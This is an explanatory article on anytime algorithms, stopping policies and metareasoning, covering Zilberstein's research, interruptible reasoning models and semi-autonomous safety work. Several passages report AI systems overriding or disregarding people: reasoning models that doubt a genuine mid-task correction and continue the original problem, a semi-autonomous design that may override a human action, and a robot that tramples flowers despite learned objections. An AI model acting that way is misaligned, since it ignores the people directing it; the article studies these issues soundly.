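With a rough plan and one second left, continuing gives an even chance of a utility of 2 or 3, minus 1 for the time. That averages 1.5, less than the 2 from stopping, so the planner should stop. With two seconds left, it has an even chance of reaching an outline with a second to spare, which is worth 5.5. Half of 5.5 plus half of 2, minus 1, is 2.75, so it should continue. Under the one-step rule, the planner would have stopped at the beginning with a utility of 2, because an outline is worth only slightly more than a rough plan. The dynamic-programming policy averages 3.75.

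The system computes this table before it starts, then looks up the entry for its current time and quality as it runs. Computing the table takes on the order of $m^2n$ operations for $m$ quality levels and $n$ time steps. The policy is optimal if the Markov assumption holds and checks use no resources.

If each check lowers the payoff by $C$, the policy must specify how long to run next and whether to then check the plan or stop without looking. In the example, starting from a rough plan, a check after one second is pointless because the planner should continue whether it has a rough plan or an outline. A check after two seconds is useful because the planner should run for a third second only if it has an outline. With that one check, the payoff is $3.75 - C$, compared with 3.375 for running three seconds without checking, so the check is worthwhile only if $C$ is less than 0.375. The method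 can therefore choose a level of monitoring between constant and none, and it reduces to fixed allocation when no check is worthwhile.

### Predicting progress from the current run

This policy is only as good as the profile behind it, which takes many solved instances to build and may fit the current problem badly. In 2018 Svegliato and colleagues replaced the profile with a forecast based on the current run alone. At each check, their program records the quality of the solution, fits a curve to all the qualities recorded so far, and extends the curve into the future. The curve has the form

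$$f(t) = \theta_1\, g(t+\theta_2) + \theta_3,$$

where $g$ is a function that levels off or slows down, such as an arctangent or a logarithm, and the program refits the three parameters every time.

They tested two stopping rules with this forecast. The myopic rule continues if the next point on the projected curve has a higher utility than the current solution, and the non-myopic rule continues if any later point does. The non-myopic rule can continue through a predicted dip in utility, but it can still stop too early on a plateau because a smooth curve fitted to a flat stretch doesn't predict a sudden jump. It also treats the forecast as certain, whereas dynamic programming accounts for the different ways the run might go.

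Svegliato and colleagues compared both rules with their 2001 counterparts on 50 instances of each problem, checking about every tenth of a second. On travelling-salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, the non-myopic rule lost 1.14 to 1.64 per cent of the achievable utility, and its 2001 counterpart lost 1.81 to 3.65 per cent. The myopic rules lost far more: 14 to 37 per cent with the new forecast and 34 to 57 per cent with a precomputed profile. On these problems, looking further ahead mattered much more than the source of the forecast.

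The source mattered more for a simulated robot, whose planner gradually reduced the probability of hitting an obstacle. The figures are average utilities, so higher is better.

| Map | Non-myopic, current run | Non-myopic, profile | Myopic, current run | Myopic, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 44.1 |
| Mine S | 87.9 | 56.0 | 86.7 | 52.9 |
| Mine L | 86.7 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 65.8 |

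This planner has diminishing returns, and the myopic rule with the new forecast came close to the non-myopic one, as the theory predicts. The myopic rule with the new forecast also beat the 2001 policy on all three maps. Svegliato and colleagues attribute this to large differences between instances, which an average profile can't capture.

They also ran the non-myopic rule on a physical robot in a room with boxes between it and its goal. When the penalty for taking time was high, the robot stopped planning early and took a dangerous path through the boxes, but when the penalty was low, it planned for longer and avoided the boxes entirely. The experiment shows that the rule works on a real machine, but it had only four settings and no competing method, so it doesn't measure how well the rule works.

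The policy lost on every problem despite a proof that it is optimal. The proof assumes that the profile models the algorithm exactly, but the experiments used an estimate. That estimate came from training problems drawn from a predicted distribution, grouped quality and time into a few bins, and reflected the processor and memory conditions under which it was built. The policy is also optimal only among those that use the current quality and time, while the curve-fitting method uses the whole history of the run, including how quickly solution quality has been improving.

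### Learning when to stop

A system can also learn a stopping policy by trial and error. In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward. The reward after each step of computing is the change in utility, so the rewards over a run add up to its total gain in utility. The program needs no model of how quality improves. It starts out equally likely to stop or continue, and it still makes some random choices while it learns.

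After 5,000 training problems, the best versions lost between 2.3 and 6.8 per cent of utility on travelling-salesman problems, averaged over 100 instances of each size. The 2001 policy, with a profile built from 2,000 solved instances, lost between 9 and 15 per cent. The best versions represented the value of stopping or continuing as a smooth function of quality and time. Versions that stored a separate value for each combination of quality and time did worse than the 2001 policy on nearly all the travelling-salesman problems and on every job-shop scheduling problem. The advantage therefore depended on generalizing from one situation to similar ones.

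Svegliato and colleagues did not include the 2018 curve-fitting method in this comparison, and the results of the two studies don't show whether it is better than learning. On 50-city problems, the 2001 policy lost 11.4 per cent in this study and only 1.8 per cent in the 2018 one, so the experimental settings evidently make a large difference. Learning has a clearer advantage when conditions change. After the number of cities changed, the learned policies adapted within 1,000 problems, while the 2001 method would have needed a new profile.

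All these methods need some measure of the current solution's quality, even if it is only an estimate from a lower bound. Budd and colleagues removed that requirement for planners that deal with uncertain outcomes, which often have no exact measure of their current plan's quality. Their program trains a neural network to determine whether more planning is worthwhile, using features of the planner's internal state, such as how many simulated trials it has run, and facts about the problem. In a car-racing task, those facts include the car's top speed and the chance that it fails to accelerate. During training, the program estimates a plan's true cost by simulating it many times, but only after the network stops the planner. The network can also change the planner's settings during a run, for example to switch from quick, rough solutions to slower, better ones.

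### Language models that can be interrupted

The same problem has returned with reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Longer working usually gives better answers but takes more time and money. Developers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, set out to make such a model interruptible, and they cite both Dean and Boddy and a 1995 paper by Zilberstein and Russell for the idea. Standard training rewards only the answer at the end of the working. Qi and colleagues cut the working off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and rewarded correct answers at every cutoff. If $P_j$ is the probability of an interruption at budget $b_j$, and $r(b_j)$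 is the expected reward for the answer at that point, the training maximizes

$$\sum_j P_j\, r(b_j).$$

This is the average height of the performance profile, weighted by how likely an interruption is at each moment. The trained model is an interruptible algorithm because its budget isn't an input.

They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks at 32 different budgets. Average accuracy across the budgets was 39.8 per cent before training, 43.0 per cent after standard training and 46.0 per cent after training with their method. At the full budget, their method reached 52.5 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for standard training. Interruptions during training explain only part of the gain. A version that used the other parts of the method but trained the reasoning only for the full budget averaged 44.9 per cent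 across the budgets.

Qi and colleagues borrow the definition of an anytime algorithm and improve its performance profile, but leave the user or the company running the model to decide when to stop. They suggest that a busy online service could cut off requests once the model has reasoned long enough to reach adequate accuracy. To decide what is adequate, the service would still need a utility function and a stopping rule.

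In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted several open-weight models that had no special training for it. They stopped the models between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the reasoning, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. But after an early stop on a hard problem, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times its normal length. A profile based only on the tokens before the interruption therefore underestimates how long the user has to wait. A controller can't use the percentages as a stopping rule, because it can't know during a run how long the full reasoning would have been. Wu and colleagues also found consistent trends when they interrupted at fixed numbers of tokens, which a controller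 could count.

Asking a model to hurry caused a different problem. On harder tasks, some models abandoned their working almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. They cite Dean and Boddy for the basic scenario, but they measure how models respond to interruptions and don't use Zilberstein's methods to decide when an interruption is worthwhile. Commercial models' interfaces don't allow the same kind of interruption, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

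In another test, they changed the problem while the model was working on it, as a patient's condition might change during a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the new information arrived late, often because the model doubted the correction and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note in the model's own voice confirming that the update was genuine solved this on the easier mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming.

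## Bounded rationality and reliable autonomous agents

The stopping policies described above are a form of metareasoning, or reasoning that monitors and controls another reasoning process. In a 2008 essay, *Metareasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Zilberstein argued that these policies also offer the most promising definition of bounded rationality, in which an agent controls its own reasoning in the best possible way. He calls this optimal metareasoning.

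### Three definitions of bounded rationality

Zilberstein compares this definition with two others. Under the loosest, an agent is boundedly rational if it uses approximate reasoning because exact reasoning takes too long. Zilberstein and Carlin (2010), in *Bounded Rationality in Multiagent Systems Using Decentralized Metareasoning*, object that this is "not very interesting" unless one can establish something about the quality of the decisions. A robot that picks its route at random because computing the best one takes too long would meet this definition.

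The strictest definition is bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian developed in 1995. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the program

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected value of running program $l$ on that machine in the environment $E$. No other agent with the same hardware does better on average. Zilberstein and Carlin accept that this is a stronger guarantee than optimal metareasoning, but they call it "much harder to achieve". A designer would have to find the best of all the programs that fit on the machine, and nobody knows how to do that for a robot of any complexity.

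Optimal metareasoning optimizes only the decisions about how to run a given planner. Dynamic programming solves that problem for a single agent with a known performance profile. The argument therefore depends on two requirements: a definition of bounded rationality should imply something about the quality of decisions, and engineers should be able to build agents that satisfy the definition.

Suppose a delivery robot has a poor planner, whose plans are worth $4(1-e^{-t})$ after $t$ seconds, and each second of planning reduces utility by 1. The robot's metareasoning is optimal if it always stops planning after $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 seconds, which gives a utility of 1.6. Another robot has a better planner, whose plans are worth $10(1-e^{-t})$, but it always plans for five seconds, which is far too long. Its utility is still 4.9, about three times the first robot's. If both planners fit on the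 hardware, neither robot is bounded optimal, because running the better planner for 2.3 seconds gives a utility of 6.7.

When a designer works out the stopping policy in advance, optimal metareasoning becomes the same maximization as bounded optimality, but over a much smaller set of programs, those that combine one particular planner with a rule for stopping it. Zilberstein's later work has enlarged this set. *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses deep reinforcement learning to adjust a planner's settings during a run as well as to stop it. *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) applies metareasoning to choose how much detail to include in the model that a robot plans with. Russell is a co-author of that paper, so proponents of the two definitions have worked together.

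### Testing the argument

Zilberstein concedes that optimal metareasoning can yield arbitrarily poor performance, as the example of the robot with the poor planner suggests. This is awkward, because he rejected approximate reasoning as a definition of bounded rationality on the grounds that it gave no guarantee about quality. He replies that the agent has a worst-case guarantee if the quality measure has an error bound.

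The reply works only for algorithms with a computable bound. Even then, the guarantee comes from the planner, and an agent with a crude stopping rule could get the same guarantee by waiting until the planner reached the bound. The bound also limits only the error in the result. It does not measure how much better a different program would have done on the same hardware, once the loss from delay is included.

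Another objection is that metareasoning takes time too. An agent that thinks about how long to think has less time left for the problem itself, and thinking about that trade-off would take still more time. Zilberstein's answer is to compute the policy for when to stop thinking in advance, which works well when one policy serves many similar problems.

It is less convincing when the agent has to control a planner on one particular problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) analyses this case for problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and its actions have uncertain results. At each moment the agent can act or let the planner run longer. To choose optimally, it needs to know how further computing would change the planner's internal state. In the paper's proof, the agent learns this by running the planner until it halts, by which time the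 agent has solved the original problem and has nothing left to decide. For some planners there may be a way that takes less computation, but the paper cannot rule out that a full run is sometimes necessary. It calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" and turns to approximations.

Zilberstein's policies avoid this difficulty because a performance profile replaces the planner's internal state with a single number, the quality of its current solution. The policy is optimal for that profile, which may be a crude model of the planner. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) avoid the difficulty differently in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, where the agent learns when, where and how to think. Their method outperformed several others on two families of test problems, but the learned policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

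Bounded optimality doesn't need to account for metareasoning separately, because any time a program spends deciding how long to think already lowers its value $V$. The best program for a given machine might do a great deal of metareasoning or none at all. Russell and Subramanian also introduced a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, in response to the complaint that bounded optimality is too hard to achieve. A program meets the weaker standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on sufficiently hard problems. The doubling schedule fits this standard well because its penalty for not knowing the deadline is a constant factor of four.

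Even the weaker standard requires comparing an agent with every other program its machine could run, which optimal metareasoning does not. Russell's account of what bounded rationality is seems better. Zilberstein's definition is easier to apply, because an engineer who already has a planner can use it without first working out which planner to build.

### When a team has to decide

Optimal metareasoning loses much of this practical advantage when several agents work together. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, consider a team in which each agent solves part of a larger problem with its own anytime algorithm. If any agent stops, the whole team stops and acts on the solutions it has. An agent can check its own progress, or the team can share everyone's progress, but both actions carry a utility penalty. Without sharing, each agent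 can only forecast the others' progress.

Suppose two robots are each working on a plan, and each plan is equally likely to be rough or finished. Another second of work would add 6 to the value of a rough plan and nothing to a finished one, but the delay would lower the team's total value by 10. Each robot can see only its own plan. A robot with a rough plan expects another second to add 6 to its own plan and, on average, 3 to its partner's. The total of 9 is less than 10, so it stops.

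The team would do better if each robot followed the rule "continue if my plan is rough". A robot with a finished plan would then stop the whole team, so the team would use the extra second only when both plans were rough, when it would gain 12 and lose 10. The robot that stopped had not considered what its partner would do. Carlin and Zilberstein call this kind of reasoning greedy, because each agent treats the others as part of the environment and assumes that they will always continue. The 2010 paper gives a similar reason for relying on a partner. If the right stopping time depends mainly on one critical task, the agent doing that task should decide when to stop.

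The best rules have to be chosen for all the agents together. With ten quality levels, an agent that decides once whether to stop or continue has $2^{10}$ possible rules, so two agents have more than a million pairs. Carlin and Zilberstein proved that the problem is NP-hard in the number of quality levels, even for a fixed number of agents that can check their own progress without penalty. Their proof starts from decentralized detection, a problem already known to be hard, in which two sensors each see part of the evidence and must reach a joint verdict without communicating. For a single agent that can check without penalty, the computation grows only with the square of the number of levels.

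Carlin and Zilberstein could still solve small cases by translating the problem into a decentralized Markov decision process, a standard model for agents that share a goal but see different information, and using an existing solver. In one experiment, two simulated rovers each planned which rocks to sample. The performance profile came from 10,000 simulated planning problems and had five quality levels and six time steps. Solving for the team's policy took 2.8 seconds on average when the rovers could check only their own progress, and 129 seconds when they could communicate. On a network-flow problem with ten quality levels and ten time steps, the times were 11.4 and 370 seconds.

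The resulting policy for one setting of the rover problem divided the work of checking between the two rovers. One ran for a single step before checking its plan, while the other ran for three. They had identical profiles, so the difference came entirely from coordination. Under the greedy policy, both rovers ran for four steps and stopped without checking.

The coordinated policies did better than the greedy ones, and communication improved the results further, although local checks also carried no penalty in the version with communication. But these experiments involved only two agents. Zilberstein and Carlin write that only the greedy approach, which ignores the other agents' decisions, worked well for larger teams.

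### Three ways to be unreliable

An agent can fail simply by stopping its planning too early or too late. A robot that delivers parcels across a park may plan for so long that its parcel is late, or set off before it has a usable route. Anytime control directly addresses the problem of when to stop planning.

The robot may also have a wrong model of its own performance. If its planner usually found good routes within two seconds on the training maps, the robot will expect the same in a park full of dead ends. Forecasts based on the current run can correct some of these errors, but they predict only how the planner's measure of quality will change. If the planner gives a high score to a route through a gate that the robot can't open, watching the score improve won't reveal the mistake.

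Finally, the utility function may leave out something people care about. Suppose it counts only delivery time, and the fastest route crosses a flower bed. A robot with an accurate profile and a perfect stopping policy will still trample the flowers. Better control can even make things worse if it gives the robot the few extra seconds of planning it needs to find that route. A stopping rule can't correct this because it takes the utility function as given.

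UMass Amherst's *Research* page still describes the overall approach of Zilberstein's group as meta-level control that accounts for the resources used in decision-making. But much of his work on reliability since 2015 uses other methods, and its connection to bounded rationality is often a matter of interpretation.

### Knowing when to rely on a person

In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015), Zilberstein considers systems that work on their own under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach their goals. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can clean one floor but can't climb the stairs to the next. He calls a state a dead end if the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help, and a live state otherwise. A Mars rover that stops and waits for instructions is in a live state as long as it can charge its battery.

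A system is "strong" if its planning takes possible human help into account and it always stays in a live state while it waits. This guarantee depends on a model of the person and assumes that they eventually respond, though they may respond late or make mistakes. To meet the guarantee, the system may have to override a human action that would lead to a dead end.

With enough time, a planner can check every state it might reach and avoid the dead ends. A real robot often has to act on an incomplete plan, so Zilberstein proposes that the planner first make sure it stays in a live state and only then minimize the cost of reaching the goal. He suggests that a fairly small partial plan can often cover everything needed for safety, even if it doesn't reach the goal. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no experiments.

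A robot that can wait safely loses less by thinking for longer, which suggests a connection to metareasoning and bounded rationality, though Zilberstein mentions neither in the body of the paper. But a car in moving traffic can't pause while its driver looks up from a book. In 2016, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein addressed that problem in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, with a model for handing control between a vehicle and its driver quickly and safely.

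Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, address the wrong model of one's own performance more directly. Their system learns from human responses how much help it needs in each situation. It has four levels of autonomy:

- With no autonomy, a person performs the action.
- With verified autonomy, the system asks for approval before it acts.
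- With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can take over.
- With unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone.

For each situation and action, the system estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or take over. It then chooses the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost, including the person's time. It must ask for permission before trying a level that its current rules forbid, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. An ordinary learning program might try the forbidden level at random, which is dangerous in a car.

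In a simulated campus, a delivery robot had to learn which doors it could open and which crossings were safe. In its first episode, it sought approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. By episode 150, it performed 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. By then it had received about 275 responses and was choosing the best level of autonomy in nearly all the states it could reach on its route. In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. After fewer than 60 responses, it chose the best level in almost 90 per cent of states.

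Basich and colleagues also proved that the system eventually learns the best level in each situation, provided that it keeps encountering every situation, the person's responses are consistent and follow a stable pattern, and the person would permit every level along the way. But "best" here depends on the person's judgment since, as they point out, the system is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be. If that person trusts the robot too much, it can learn to work unsupervised at something it does badly. Unsupervised actions also produce no human feedback in this design, so if a robot's arm weakens after it has learned to open doors alone, human feedback won't reveal the problem.

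Basich and colleagues call their model "introspective" but don't present it as metareasoning. It still closely resembles metareasoning, since the system uses a model of its own abilities to decide how to operate. The main difference is that the system controls how much a person is involved, rather than how long the planner runs, as a stopping policy does.

### Safety and side effects

Two other papers apply metareasoning to safety explicitly. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) extends it from stopping an algorithm to switching between decision processes. An autonomous car drives with a simplified model of the road and sometimes meets situations the model doesn't cover. The paper's system combines the main driving process with exception handlers, each for a particular kind of unexpected situation. Because the car's situation is uncertain,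 the metareasoning uses a probability for each possible situation.

Svegliato, Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein went further in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), with a system that runs several safety processes in parallel with the task process. Each safety process monitors one concern and recommends changes to how the system operates. A separate component resolves conflicts between the recommendations to reduce the severity of the safety concerns while interfering as little as possible with the task. They demonstrated the system on a simulated planetary rover. This design makes safety less dependent on a single utility function, but designers still have to specify each concern in advance. For example, a rover with safety processes for steep slopes and dust has no protection from a hazard its designers didn't think of.

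Research on negative side effects starts from exactly that problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define these as undesirable effects of an agent's actions that its model leaves out. One of their two remedies is to learn a penalty for such effects from feedback. The agent still gives priority to its assigned task, but it may accept a slightly worse result in order to reduce the penalty. If $V^{\pi}$ is the expected reward for the task under policy $\pi$, and $V^*$ is the highest possible reward, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest penalty among those with

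$$V^{\pi} \ge V^* - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slack, the largest loss that the designer will accept.

Suppose the shortest route across the park takes 100 seconds and crosses the flower bed, and the designer allows a slack of 10 seconds. The robot goes around the flowers if that takes 108 seconds, but if it takes 112, the robot tramples them, even though it has learned that people object. The slack keeps the robot useful, but it also limits how much weight the robot can give to that objection.

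The other remedy is for a person to change the environment, for example by putting a small fence around the flower bed. This can work without changing the robot's utility function, as long as somebody has noticed the problem and is willing to fix it. The article's abstract attributes side effects to incomplete models and does not mention metareasoning. Limited knowledge is part of bounded rationality in the broad sense, but these methods change what the agent optimizes, whereas anytime control changes how long it spends optimizing.

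Side effects can also arise when individually harmless actions combine. For example, two robots might each leave a trolley in a corridor that has room to pass one trolley but not both. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, study teams of agents that have independent tasks but whose side effects depend on each other's actions. Their method again learns from human feedback and allows some slack in the main tasks. In two test domains, it reduced side effects more than methods without collaboration between agents.

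Zilberstein has also worked on learning what people want. His ML Anthology page lists a 2025 paper, *MAPLE*, on active preference learning guided by large language models. In active preference learning, a program chooses which questions to ask people about their preferences. This could help a designer find out about the flower bed before the robot reaches it, if one of the questions brings it up.
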